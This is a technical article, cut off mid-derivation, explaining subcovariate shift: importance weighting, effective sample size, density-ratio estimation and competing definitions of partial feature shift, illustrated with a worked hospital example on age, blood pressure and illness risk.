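# Subcovariate shift: learning when only some features change distribution

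## Covariate shift and the usual ways to correct for it

In subcovariate shift, only some of the input features drive the difference between the data used to train a model and the data it is later used on. Subcovariate shift is a special case of covariate shift, which statisticians and machine-learning researchers have studied under that name since 2000. Most of the tools for handling it come from that research.

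A hospital fits a model to predict, from a patient's age, blood pressure and laboratory results, whether that patient will have a heart attack within a year. A second hospital, with older patients, adopts the model. Two patients with identical records run the same risk at either hospital. The model's average error may still rise at the second hospital, because most of its patients are older and the first hospital had few such patients. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) use hospitals with different demographics as their example of covariate shift in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*. Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014) remark in *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions* that clinicians often know little more about a new population than that its age or sex mix will differ.

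The features are $X$, and the label, the outcome to predict, is $Y$. Training examples come from a source distribution $P$, and the model $f$ is then used on a target distribution $Q$. A loss $L(f(x),y)$ measures how bad the prediction $f(x)$ is when the outcome is $y$, such as the squared error, or 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected risk is the average loss over a distribution. The second hospital needs a model with a low $R_Q(f)=E_Q[L(f(X),Y)]$, but ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training examples, which approximates $R_P(f)$.

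*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey by Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of $X$ between $P$ and $Q$ while the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ stays the same. In label shift, the frequency of the labels changes but the distribution of the features given the label does not, as when a disease becomes more common but looks the same in those who have it. In concept shift, the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ changes, as when a new drug lowers the risk of patients whose records look like those of earlier patients.

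### Reweighting the training data

The standard remedy goes back to the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira, who in 2000 proposed to count each training example in proportion to how much more common its features are in the target than in the source. Let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the two densities of the features, and let $\ell_f(x)$ be the average loss of $f$ on cases with features $x$. Under covariate shift $\ell_f$ is the same function in both places, so

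$$R_Q(f)=\int q(x)\,\ell_f(x)\,dx=\int p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell_f(x)\,dx=E_P\big[w(X)\,L(f(X),Y)\big].$$

The ratio $w(x)=q(x)/p(x)$ is the importance weight. Averaging $w(x_i)L(f(x_i),y_i)$ over the training examples gives an unbiased estimate of the target risk.

Suppose age group is the only feature, and 80% of the first hospital's patients are under 65 but only 40% of the second's are. The model is wrong for 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones, so its error rate is 8% in the first hospital and 14% in the second. The weights are 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for a younger patient and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for an older one. With these weights, the error rate on the first hospital's records is 0.8 × 0.5 × 5% + 0.2 × 3 × 20% = 14%, the same as in the second hospital.

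The derivation divides by $p(x)$, so it requires overlap, meaning that anything that can occur under $Q$ can also occur under $P$. If the first hospital never admitted anyone over 90, no weight can make up for the missing records. Adil and Błasiok (2025), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, note that with fully disjoint populations the task is impossible even if both densities are known exactly, because no outcomes have been observed in the region $Q$ covers.

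The weights depend only on the features, so estimating them requires a sample of target inputs but no target labels. The second hospital can supply last month's admissions long before it learns who fell ill. Survey statisticians and epidemiologists have long used the same weighting under other names. Lang, Zhang and Liu (2026) explain in *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* how two classical problems, data missing at random and causal inference without hidden confounding, reduce to covariate shift.

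### When a few examples carry most of the weight

An unbiased estimate can still be a very noisy one. The usual gauge is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which equals $n$ when all weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single example outweighs the rest. As the sample grows, the fraction $n_{\text{eff}}/n$ tends to $1/E_P[w^2]$. In the hospital example $E_P[w^2]$ = 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 9 = 2, so a thousand weighted records are worth about five hundred unweighted ones.

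Finite-sample learning guarantees also depend on the second moment $E_P[w^2]$. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010) showed in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* that if this moment is finite, the target risk for model classes of limited complexity exceeds the weighted training risk by at most an amount that shrinks roughly as $n^{-3/8}$, even when the weights are unbounded. If the weights are bounded, the rate improves to $n^{-1/2}$. The label shift bounds in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (2019) use the same quantity, with weights that depend on $Y$ instead of $X$.

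For Gaussian distributions, the condition is that the source's standard deviation exceeds about 0.71 times the target's. Cortes and colleagues tested a two-dimensional classification problem on both sides of this threshold. When the source's standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's, weighted learning converged fairly quickly. At 0.3 times, the error was still close to 50% after 5,000 training points. They explain the failure with a more extreme case, in which the source has standard deviation 1 and the target 10. The outermost of $n$ training points lies about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ from the centre, but its weight is on the order of $n^{0.99}$, so a few such points determine which model comes out best.

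Unbounded weights do not always do this much damage. Liu and colleagues give an example where the source is uniform between 0 and 1 and the target has density $-\log x$. The weight grows without limit near zero, but its second moment is only 2, as in the hospital example, so the effective sample size is half the actual sample size.

Adding features generally reduces the effective sample size. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, proved that an added feature can never raise the large-sample value of $n_{\text{eff}}/n$. In their illustration, the source is a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, the target is the same Gaussian moved by $\lambda$ along every axis, and the fraction equals $\exp(-d\lambda^2)$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and 10,000 training examples, the effective sample size is about 7,800 with one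 feature, 820 with ten, and three with thirty-two. The label depended only on the first feature, but the test error of decision trees trained with the true weights still grew with the number of dimensions.

They found similar results on ten real datasets, which they padded with noise to at least 32 features and split to create a strong artificial shift. Training with the true weights often did far worse than selecting the features that predict the label and then weighting with estimated ratios. This was a stress test, since they kept only the 75 splits with the most harmful shift out of 7,200 simulated. It still shows that knowing the weights exactly doesn't fix the problem of a small effective sample.

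The usual remedy is to shrink the weights, either by capping them or by *tempering* them, which means raising them to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0 ignores the shift, a power of 1 corrects for it fully, and powers in between reduce variance at the expense of some bias. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) builds tempering into least-squares fitting, and *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) justifies both capping and tempering by their effect on the second moment. Tempering sometimes has to be strong, as in *Tabular foundation models for the estimation of probabilistic quasar photometric redshifts* (2026). Astronomers know the distances of quasars with a measured spectrum, but these quasars are an unrepresentative sample of those in the survey. Keeping the effective sample at 30% of the test set required raising the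 weights to the power 0.36, which leaves a good part of the shift uncorrected.

### Estimating the ratio

Outside simulations, practitioners also have to estimate $w$. The obvious way is to estimate both densities and divide. *Machine Learning for the Production of Official Statistics* (2025), which reweights private-agency data for Japanese labour statistics, gives the usual objection that division amplifies errors, especially where the denominator is small, and that density estimation is already unreliable in many dimensions. Adil and Błasiok proved that this method still works with a moderate number of samples if the densities belong to a family that is easy to learn, the weights are rarely large, and the algorithm discards examples whose estimated weight exceeds a cut-off.

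Most methods estimate the density ratio directly. A popular one trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. With equal numbers of each, a predicted probability $c(x)$ that $x$ came from the target gives the weight $c(x)/(1-c(x))$. Adil and Błasiok also gave the first full guarantee for the logistic-regression version, when both distributions belong to the same exponential family (Gaussians, for instance). Their bound on the number of samples grows as $\varepsilon^{-8}$ in the tolerated error $\varepsilon$, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 256. This is an upper bound, so fewer samples may be enough in practice.

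Direct estimators become unstable when source and target barely overlap, a problem called the density chasm. One response is to build a chain of intermediate distributions and multiply the ratios between neighbours, but this takes a separate network for each link, and *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) notes that a short chain only partly closes the chasm. Newer score-based methods replace the chain with a continuous path and add up the small changes in log density along it. They are more accurate under large shifts but slow to evaluate. In *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reduced that sum to one network evaluation. On tabular data, this cut computing time by up to 68-fold compared with methods that need 75 evaluations, with competitive accuracy. Neural estimators also depend on large training sets,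 as *Projection Pursuit Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) points out.

Density ratios with no upper bound need separate treatment. Liu and colleagues first estimate the ratio of the target density to the density of a source-target mixture. This ratio cannot exceed a fixed bound, and they truncate its estimate before converting it to a target-to-source ratio. Their regression estimates converge at near-optimal rates under a range of smoothness conditions, provided the unlabeled sample grows fast enough with the labeled one.

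Estimated weights are not always worse than true ones. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) studies prediction sets that should contain the right answer with a stated frequency, in a simple model where the shift has one unknown parameter. Estimating that parameter from a separate source sample added variance. When it was estimated from the same examples used to calibrate the sets, the errors partly cancelled. This added no variance when the target sample was equally large, and with a target sample four times as large, the result varied less than with the true weights. However, a one-parameter shift is much simpler than a shift involving thirty unknown features.

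A plug-in estimator avoids the ratio by fitting an outcome model on the source and averaging its predictions over the target inputs. Lang and colleagues cite earlier work that ranks it below kernel mean matching, which picks weights to make the source features resemble the target's. Adil and Błasiok reply, in effect, that when kernel mean matching can represent the outcome function, its standard analysis does not show better sample complexity than the plug-in estimator's. "Doubly robust" estimators combine an outcome model with weights and stay consistent if either is correct.

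### When weighting changes the fitted model

These corrections may be unnecessary for fitting a model, as opposed to measuring its error. If the true relation between features and label lies within the model class, one setting of the parameters is right for every patient. The unweighted fit approaches that setting whatever the age mix, and weights mostly add noise. If no setting is right for every patient, the fit has to compromise, and the weights determine how much the error on each patient counts. Wen and colleagues illustrate this by fitting straight lines. If the true relation is a cubic curve over a wide interval and the target inputs lie in a narrow part of it, a line fitted to the whole interval can be badly wrong on those inputs, and reweighting helps a great deal. Reweighting hardly matters when the true relation is almost straight.

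Shimodaira had already shown that when the parametric model is correct and the sample is large, no weighted fit does better than the unweighted one. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) extended this result to finite samples and all possible methods, showing that no method's worst-case guarantee improves on that of unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. They also proved that weighted maximum likelihood is optimal in certain misspecified cases with bounded weights.

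Even flexible models can need importance weights under covariate shift. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) examines kernel ridge regression, which ranges from linear to highly flexible models depending on the kernel. The fit converges to the best approximation for the source without weights and for the target with them. These approximations are the same if the model class contains the true function, but a class of smooth functions, for example, does not contain a discontinuous one. Greater capacity narrows the gap between them, which agrees with reports that large neural networks are fairly robust to covariate shift and that class-based weights influence them mainly early in training. Unweighted fitting can also be provably suboptimal when the model class is correct, as in work on kernel methods that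 Ge and colleagues mention.

Weights are still needed in evaluation, because the 8% and the 14% in the hospital example are error rates of the same model.

### The price of weighting every feature

Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, distinguish two problems with using a ratio that must describe the change in every feature. The ratio is difficult to estimate, and even when it is known, a shift in an irrelevant feature, such as the weekday of admission, makes the weights more uneven and the estimates noisier without adding information about the disease. They propose using the labels to learn a summary of $d$ numbers that keeps all the information the $p$ original features contain about the label, and weighting on that summary. If such a summary exists and the functions involved have smoothness $\beta$, their bound on the excess risk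 improves from about $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+p)}$ to $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$. For $\beta = 2$, halving the bound takes about 4,000 times as much data with twenty features, and eight times as much with a summary of two numbers.

Such a summary requires knowing which features matter for the label. The second hospital's staff may instead know which features are distributed differently at the two hospitals. How does it help to know that only some features change distribution?

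## What it means for only some features to shift

The answer depends on what the staff mean by "only some features". Suppose they report that only the age mix differs between the two hospitals. Blood pressure rises with age, so the hospital with older patients also has more patients with high blood pressure, even if 70-year-olds have the same readings at both places. The staff could correctly say that blood pressure has shifted, because the average reading is higher, or that it has not, because its relationship with age is the same. These two descriptions lead to different mathematics.

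### The definition

Divide the features $X$ into two blocks, the shifting features $Z$ and the stable features $W$. This division is the partition. Under subcovariate shift,

$$Q(z,w,y)=Q(z)\,P(w\mid z)\,P(y\mid z,w).$$

The source distribution has the same three factors, except that the first is $P(z)$. Sharing the last factor is the ordinary covariate shift assumption. Sharing the middle factor is an additional assumption that, among patients with the same $Z$, the other features $W$ have the same distribution at both hospitals. The marginal distribution of $W$ over all patients can still differ between the hospitals, and usually does. If $Z$ contains every feature, the definition reduces to covariate shift, and if $Z$ is empty, nothing shifts.

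Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, treat $Z$ as the only features and the pair $(W,Y)$ as the outcome. Subcovariate shift then becomes plain covariate shift with a more complicated outcome, and their results carry over. In their example, $Z$ is the place a picture comes from. Popular image datasets come mostly from western Europe and the United States, and a developer may want a model that works equally well elsewhere. The definition requires that pictures from any one place have the same distribution in training and in use.

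The following example uses three binary variables. Let $Z=1$ mean that a patient is 65 or older, $W=1$ that the patient has high blood pressure, and $Y=1$ that the patient falls ill. As before, 20% of the first hospital's patients and 60% of the second's are 65 or older. At both hospitals, 80% of older patients and 40% of younger ones have high blood pressure. The risks of illness are invented and are much higher than the real risks of a heart attack.

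| Age ($Z$) | Blood pressure ($W$) | Share of patients, $P$ | Share of patients, $Q$ | Ratio $Q/P$ | Risk $P(Y=1\mid z,w)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 65 (0) | normal (0) | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| under 65 (0) | high (1) | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 65 or over (1) | normal (0) | 0.04 | 0.12 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 65 or over (1) | high (1) | 0.16 | 0.48 | 3 | 0.9 |

The ratio takes only two values, one for each age group, because the factor for blood pressure cancels in the division.

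High blood pressure still becomes more common overall, rising from 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 48% at the first hospital to 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 64% at the second. An analyst who compared the hospitals one feature at a time would find a difference in both features and might wrongly conclude that the staff had left one out. The analyst has to compare patients within age groups, where the frequency of high blood pressure is the same at both hospitals. The overall frequency of illness also rises, from 31% to 56%, although no patient's risk changes.

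### Other names for it

The word "subcovariate" is uncommon. The closest established term is *sparse covariate shift*, which Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) define in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*. Their definition requires that, given some set of $m$ of the $d$ features, the label and the remaining features have the same joint distribution in source and target. This is the equation above, except that the set only has to exist and need not be specified in advance.

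*Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) uses the same term in work on finding the features responsible for a shift. More than one set of features can satisfy the definition. In the example, both $\{\text{age}\}$ and $\{\text{age, blood pressure}\}$ do, because a ratio that depends on age alone is also a function of age and blood pressure. Amoukou and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set. They prove that if a unique smallest set generated the shift, it is also the smallest set whose density ratio turns the source distribution into the target distribution. In the example, age is enough, because multiplying the first hospital's shares by 0.5 and 3 reproduces the second hospital's shares exactly.

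A partition that lists too many features as shifting is thus still true, though it claims less. One that lists too few is false.

### When the other features keep their overall distribution

The staff might have meant something else: the two hospitals treat the same kinds of patients, but doctors at the second order a certain blood test more readily. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, wanted to study changes of this sort. Let $Z$ now record whether a doctor ordered the test, and let $W$ be the patient's age and medical history. The patient population stays as it was and the ordering of tests moves, so

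$$Q(z,w,y)=P(w)\,Q(z\mid w)\,P(y\mid z,w).$$

This is still covariate shift, but now the marginal distribution of $W$ stays the same and only the distribution of $Z$ given $W$ changes. This also changes the distribution of $W$ given $Z$. For example, if doctors start to order the test for younger people, the tested patients become younger on average.

Subbaswamy and colleagues call the features in $Z$ mutable and those in $W$ immutable, although they swap the two letters. They fixed the immutable ones for a practical reason. When they searched for conditions under which a real diagnostic model would do badly, and allowed all the features to shift, the worst case had a very different age distribution, which revealed little about the risk from a new testing policy. Once they held the patient population fixed, the worst case involved only the ordering of tests. They add that such a shift can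 represent a real policy change only if the fixed variables include enough to adjust for confounding, meaning other influences on both the ordering of tests and what follows from it. Their framework also allows the immutable set to be empty, in which case the remaining features change only because the mutable ones do, as in the definition of subcovariate shift.

Reading (A) is subcovariate shift as defined above, and reading (B) is the version that fixes the marginal of $W$. They can disagree even when the staff describe the change in $Z$ perfectly. In the age and blood pressure example, when the share of older patients rises to 60%, high blood pressure becomes more common under (A) but has to stay at 48% under (B). It stays there if, for example, older patients make up 60% of those with high blood pressure and 60% of those without. Then only 48% of older patients have high blood pressure,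 instead of 80%, and the overall frequency of illness is 49% instead of 56%. The density ratio then takes four values, and for an older patient with normal blood pressure it is 7.8, compared with 3 under (A).

If age and blood pressure were independent at the first hospital, a shift of type (A) would not change the overall frequency of high blood pressure, and it would also satisfy (B). When the features are correlated, the staff have to choose between (A) and (B), and it helps to ask which feature comes first. Age comes before blood pressure, so blood pressure given age plausibly stays the same when the age mix changes. A test order comes after age, so there is no reason to expect the ages of tested patients to stay the same when doctors change their ordering habits.

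*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) makes this ordering part of the assumption. It defines an "s-partial conditional covariate shift", in which the distribution of some features given a set of baseline variables changes, while the distribution of the remaining features given the baseline variables and the shifting features stays the same. In its hospital readmission example, the hypothesis is that certain diagnosis codes lie upstream of the rest. The definition combines both readings, since the shifting features respond to the baseline variables and the remaining features respond to the shifting ones.

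*Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (Liu and Ziebart, 2017) also contains a relative of (B). It describes covariate shift "in only certain feature views", where a view is a group of features. Liu and Ziebart construct an intermediate distribution in which one group keeps its training marginal and the other features follow their target distribution given that group. They expect patterns in the training data to carry over to this intermediate distribution, but the target itself may differ from it.

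### When only the label's relation to some features is fixed

A third assumption, reading (C), concerns the label alone. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, assume that there is a subset $S$ of the features for which

$$Q(y\mid x_S)=P(y\mid x_S).$$

Any feature can change distribution, and the features outside $S$ can also change their relation to the label. (C) is the same as the covariate shift assumption when $S$ contains every feature, and weaker than it when $S$ is smaller.

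In their main example, the features in $S$ influence the label, which in turn influences one further feature, with a strength that differs between environments. For example, half of the patients of a certain age and blood pressure might be ill at each of two hospitals. Doctors at the first hospital notice symptoms that the records leave out, and order a test for 90% of the ill patients and 10% of the healthy ones. Doctors at the second hospital order it for half of each group. A patient with a test order then has a 90% chance of being ill at the first hospital and a 50% chance at the second. Covariate shift fails for the full record, because identical records carry different risks at the two hospitals, but it still holds for age and blood pressure alone. In the earlier testing example, doctors ordered tests based on recorded age and history, so a test order revealed nothing more about the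 illness.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues recommend predicting from $S$ alone when no labels from the target are available, and prove that this gives the smallest worst-case error over all targets that satisfy the assumption. With data from several training environments, an analyst can test whether the label's relation to $S$ is the same in all of them, but can't test in advance whether it will also hold in the target. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge this, and doubt that anything nontrivial can be proved about an unseen environment without a similar assumption.

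### Why dropping the shifting feature can do harm

Their recommendation is easy to misapply. Even if age is what changed, under subcovariate shift it can be a mistake to leave it out and predict from blood pressure, the stable feature.

At the first hospital, the risk for a patient with high blood pressure is

$$P(Y=1\mid W=1)=\frac{0.32\times 0.3+0.16\times 0.9}{0.48}=0.50.$$

At the second hospital, the same calculation gives a risk of $(0.16\times 0.3+0.48\times 0.9)/0.64=0.75$ for patients with high blood pressure, because older patients make up three quarters of this group, compared with a third at the first hospital. For patients with normal blood pressure, the risk rises from 13% to 23%. A model that doesn't use age averages over the age mix in its training data, and only that mix has changed between the hospitals.

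Dropping blood pressure is much safer. The risk given age alone is 82% for older patients and 18% for younger ones at both hospitals, because the distribution of blood pressure given age is the same at both, and so is the risk given both features. A model based on age alone correctly predicts that 56% of the second hospital's patients will fall ill, while a model based on blood pressure alone predicts 37%. The mean squared error of the predicted probabilities at the second hospital is 0.128 with both features, 0.148 with age alone and 0.228 with blood pressure alone.

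Under reading (C), the set $S$ can therefore be $\{\text{age}\}$, the feature that shifts, or both features. It cannot be $\{\text{blood pressure}\}$, the stable feature, because that set is not invariant.

Dirk Tasche's *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) studies whether covariate shift survives when some features are removed. His *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) gives two conditions under which it does. The first covers every possible covariate shift. It requires the remaining features, $t$, to be sufficient, meaning that they predict the label as well as the full set $x$ does: $P(y\mid t)=P(y\mid x)$. Blood pressure alone fails this condition, because age affects the risk of patients with the same blood pressure. The weekday of admission could be removed without any loss.

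The second condition applies to only one target and is easier to meet. It requires the importance weight to be unrelated to the label among source cases with the same remaining features. If age remains, every patient in an age group has the same weight, so the condition holds. If only blood pressure remains, the patients with weight 3 are the older ones, who are more often ill, so the condition fails. Tasche notes that checking this condition requires estimating the weights, which can be as hard as obtaining the full prediction model.

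### Minimal stable variable sets

Researchers in a field called stable learning use the word "stable" in yet another way. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization*, call a set of features $S$ a stable variable set if

$$E_P[Y\mid S]=E_P[Y\mid X],$$

so that knowing the other features would not change the expected label. A minimal stable variable set is one from which no feature can be removed. If every combination of feature values has positive density in the source, there is exactly one minimal set, and the stable sets are those that contain it. Without that condition uniqueness can fail: if one feature is a copy of another, either will do.

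Xu and colleagues prove that under covariate shift, when the target covers the same range of inputs as the source, a set of features $S$ allows the best possible prediction in the target if and only if it is a stable variable set in the source. This is because covariate shift leaves the expected label given all the features unchanged, so that expectation depends only on $S$ in the target exactly when it does in the source. The theorem assumes that the learning method can approximate this expectation whatever its form, but it does not require knowing which features will shift.

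In the example, the minimal stable variable set contains both age and blood pressure, because each affects the risk when the other is held fixed. If the risk were 82% for all older patients and 18% for all younger ones, whatever their blood pressure, the minimal set would contain only age, which is the feature that shifts. *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* (Yu, Cui and colleagues, 2022) calls the features in the minimal set stable variables and all others unstable. These terms describe how reliably a feature predicts the label, so a feature's own distribution can change completely without affecting which group it belongs to.

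An expert asked for "the stable features" could correctly give opposite answers, depending on what "stable" means. A doctor might name blood pressure if the question is which features will keep their distribution among patients of the same age, but age if the question is which features have a dependable relation to the illness.

### When the label moves as well

Chen and colleagues defined sparse covariate shift mainly as a special case of a broader idea, *sparse joint shift*. Here the label can move together with the shifting features, and the remaining features keep their distribution given both:

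$$Q(z,w,y)=Q(z,y)\,P(w\mid z,y).$$

The paper's example is a company that predicts which customers will leave. Two years after the company trained its model, customers are leaving at a higher rate in some states and a lower rate in others. Within each state, though, the customers who leave look like those who left before, and the customers who stay look like those who stayed before. If $Z$ is empty, subcovariate shift is the same as label shift.

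Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), in *A generalized approach to label shift*, write $Q(z,y)$ as $Q(z)\,Q(y\mid z)$. Subcovariate shift is the case where only $Q(z)$ changes. They consider it of minor interest for classification because each patient's risk stays the same, though a model's error rate can still change. They concentrate instead on changes in $Q(y\mid z)$. In their illustration, a disease affects 20% of younger and 40% of older people in the source, and 10% and 50% in the target. If the two age groups are the same size, 30% of people are ill in both populations, so a method that checks only for a change in the overall frequency detects no shift.

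The difference from subcovariate shift is easy to see in the hospital example. Suppose a prevention programme halves the illness rate among older patients at the second hospital, from 82% to 41%, while the ill and the healthy in each age group look as they did before. An older patient with high blood pressure no longer has a 90% risk. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk prove that the new risk follows from the old one by

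$$q(y\mid z,w)\;\propto\;p(y\mid z,w)\,\frac{q(y\mid z)}{p(y\mid z)},$$

rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. For this patient it gives 58%. Covariate shift has failed, and a model trained at the first hospital would need correcting even if it had been perfect there.

The programme also changes the distribution of the features. Among older patients, 88% of the ill but 44% of the healthy have high blood pressure, so when fewer older patients are ill, the share with high blood pressure falls from 80% to 62%.

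This trace is the key to a theorem in Tasche (2023), in *Sparse Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*. It relates three properties that a given partition may have:

- Covariate shift: $Q(y\mid z,w)=P(y\mid z,w)$.
- Sparse joint shift: $Q(w\mid z,y)=P(w\mid z,y)$.
- Conditional distribution invariance: $Q(w\mid z)=P(w\mid z)$.

Under mild conditions, any two of covariate shift, sparse joint shift and conditional distribution invariance imply the third. Sparse covariate shift is conditional distribution invariance together with either covariate shift or sparse joint shift.

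The first of these statements is easy to prove. Multiplying $P(w\mid z)$ by $P(y\mid z,w)$ gives $P(w,y\mid z)$, so if neither factor changes, the product doesn't either. Conversely, if $P(w,y\mid z)$ is unchanged, summing over the labels shows that $P(w\mid z)$ is unchanged, and dividing the first by the second shows that $P(y\mid z,w)$ is unchanged too.

The second statement depends on the trace. Under sparse joint shift, a change in the illness rate of older patients would change how many of them have high blood pressure. If that number has not changed, neither has the illness rate, so each patient's risk must be the same as before. The argument works only if blood pressure differs between ill and healthy patients of the same age, which Tasche states as a condition on the rank of a matrix. If blood pressure were unrelated to illness among patients of the same age, the illness rate could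 halve without any visible effect on the features. Sparse joint shift and conditional distribution invariance would then both hold, but covariate shift would not.

It also matters whether the shifting features are specified in advance. Chen and colleagues must infer both the set of shifting features and the change in the labels from unlabeled target data, and their guarantee of a unique answer requires the set to be small. If more than half of the features might shift, two candidate sets can together include every feature, so no feature stays fixed under both to tell them apart. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk take the set $Z$ as given and allow it to be any size. Subcovariate shift with a specified partition has no size limit either, since its definition holds even when $Z$ contains every feature.

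The theorem also separates the part of the declaration that the hospital can check from the part it cannot. Conditional distribution invariance involves only the features, so the second hospital can test it on last month's admissions by comparing blood pressure within age groups. If it holds and the rank condition is met, covariate shift and sparse joint shift either both hold or both fail. Tasche suggests assuming covariate shift, which is easier to handle, if there is reason to believe in either. But both can fail even when the invariance holds. Tasche constructs a target in which the features behave exactly as declared but every risk is squared, so 90% becomes 81% and 50% becomes 25%. The second hospital's admissions would match the table, and the staff would not discover the change until they learned who had fallen ill.

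## Theory when target inputs are available: reweighting only the shifting features

If the staff correctly declare that only the age mix shifts, an analyst can compare the second hospital's admissions with the first hospital's records on age alone. Ordinary importance weighting would still compare them on every feature at once.

### Why the stable features cancel

Whatever the shift, the density ratio splits into a factor for the shifting features and a factor for the rest:

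$$\frac{q(z,w)}{p(z,w)}=\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\cdot\frac{q(w\mid z)}{p(w\mid z)}.$$

Under subcovariate shift, $W$ has the same distribution given $Z$ in both places. The last fraction therefore equals 1, and

$$R_Q(f)=E_P\left[\frac{q(Z)}{p(Z)}\,L(f(X),Y)\right].$$

The model $f$ can still use every feature. Only the weight ignores $W$.

In the running example, the weights are 0.5 for younger patients and 3 for older ones. At the first hospital, 30.8% of patients fall ill, made up of 14.4% who are younger and ill and 16.4% who are older and ill. The weighted rate is 0.5 × 0.144 + 3 × 0.164 = 0.564, which is the true rate at the second hospital. As before, the effective sample size is half the nominal size.

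An analyst who knew the true density ratio for age and blood pressure together would get exactly the same weights, and so the same effective sample. The partition cannot improve anything that depends only on the true weights. Wang and Rudin (2017), in *Extreme Dimension Reduction for Handling Covariate Shift*, give a lemma that makes this precise. They keep a few dimensions $U$ of the data, discard the rest, $V$, and write the second moment of the full weights as

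$$E_P\left[\left(\frac{q(U)}{p(U)}\right)^2 E_P\left[\left(\frac{q(V\mid U)}{p(V\mid U)}\right)^2\,\Big|\,U\right]\right].$$

The inner average is at least 1, so discarding dimensions never lowers the large-sample effective size. If the partition is correct, meaning that the distribution of $V$ given $U$ has not changed, the average equals 1 and their bound on the bias from discarding $V$ is zero. Discarding $V$ then adds no bias and leaves the large-sample effective size unchanged.

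By the same reasoning, extra features shrank the effective sample in Maia Polo and Vicente's Gaussian illustration because every one of them had shifted. If only the first feature had shifted, adding the stable ones would have left the effective sample at about 7,800.

Large weights also remain a problem. *Minimax Optimal Two-Stage Algorithm for Moment Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies how well the target average of an unknown function, or of a power of it, can be estimated from noise-free values at source points. If no weight exceeds $B$, the paper's lower bound on the worst-case error grows in proportion to $B$. In the hospital example, $B$ is 3 whether or not the weights include blood pressure. For sufficiently smooth functions, the paper's rate for the worst-case error is $n^{-1/2-s/d}$, where $s$ measures smoothness and $d$ is the number of features.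 Declaring which features shift does not reduce $d$, because the outcome can still depend on all the features.

### What the reduced weight makes easier

The main benefit of reweighting only the shifting features is that the weights are easier to estimate. With 100 records from each hospital, an analyst who estimates the weight for older patients from age alone divides a share of about 60% by a share of about 20%. The result is 3, with a standard error of about 0.65. An analyst who estimates a separate weight for older patients with normal blood pressure has only about four such patients at the first hospital and twelve at the second. The true weight is still 3, but the standard error is about 1.7. Twenty more yes-or-no features would divide the patients into about four million groups, most of them empty, but the age weights would be no harder to estimate.

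Methods that estimate the ratio without dividing patients into groups also benefit, because they learn a function of fewer variables, but some of their requirements stay the same. For example, the convergence guarantees of Liu and colleagues assume that the weights have a finite moment of some order above 2. The ratio for $Z$ satisfies this exactly when the full ratio does, since the two are equal.

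Wang and Rudin's simulations give some idea of how much a low-dimensional ratio can help. In one, the data had twelve features, the label depended on two of them, and they arranged the shift so that discarding dimensions introduced no bias. Their method searched for a single dimension that predicted the label well and kept the weights even. With 50 training examples, its average test loss was 0.16, against 0.26 for both ordinary importance weighting and no weighting. With 200 examples, the losses were 0.14 and 0.25. The method also fitted its predictor to that one dimension, so the better weights account for only part of the gain. On real data, it helped only in some cases.

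Overlap is also easier to establish, because the analyst only has to check it for $Z$. If every age at the second hospital also occurs at the first, then every combination of age and blood pressure at the second does too, because each age group has the same range of blood pressures at both. A finite set of records can still lack a particular combination, and a method that matches patients on every feature then has no match for it. The age weights remain usable, and their estimate of the target risk is still unbiased over repeated samples.

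Using the formula requires complete records with outcomes from the first hospital, but only the distribution of $Z$ from the second. A published table of the second hospital's patient ages would be enough.

### The weight when the stable features keep their overall distribution

Reading (B), the test-ordering case, fixes the marginal distribution of $W$ instead. Splitting the density ratio in the other order gives

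$$\frac{q(z,w)}{p(z,w)}=\frac{q(w)}{p(w)}\cdot\frac{q(z\mid w)}{p(z\mid w)}=\frac{q(z\mid w)}{p(z\mid w)},$$

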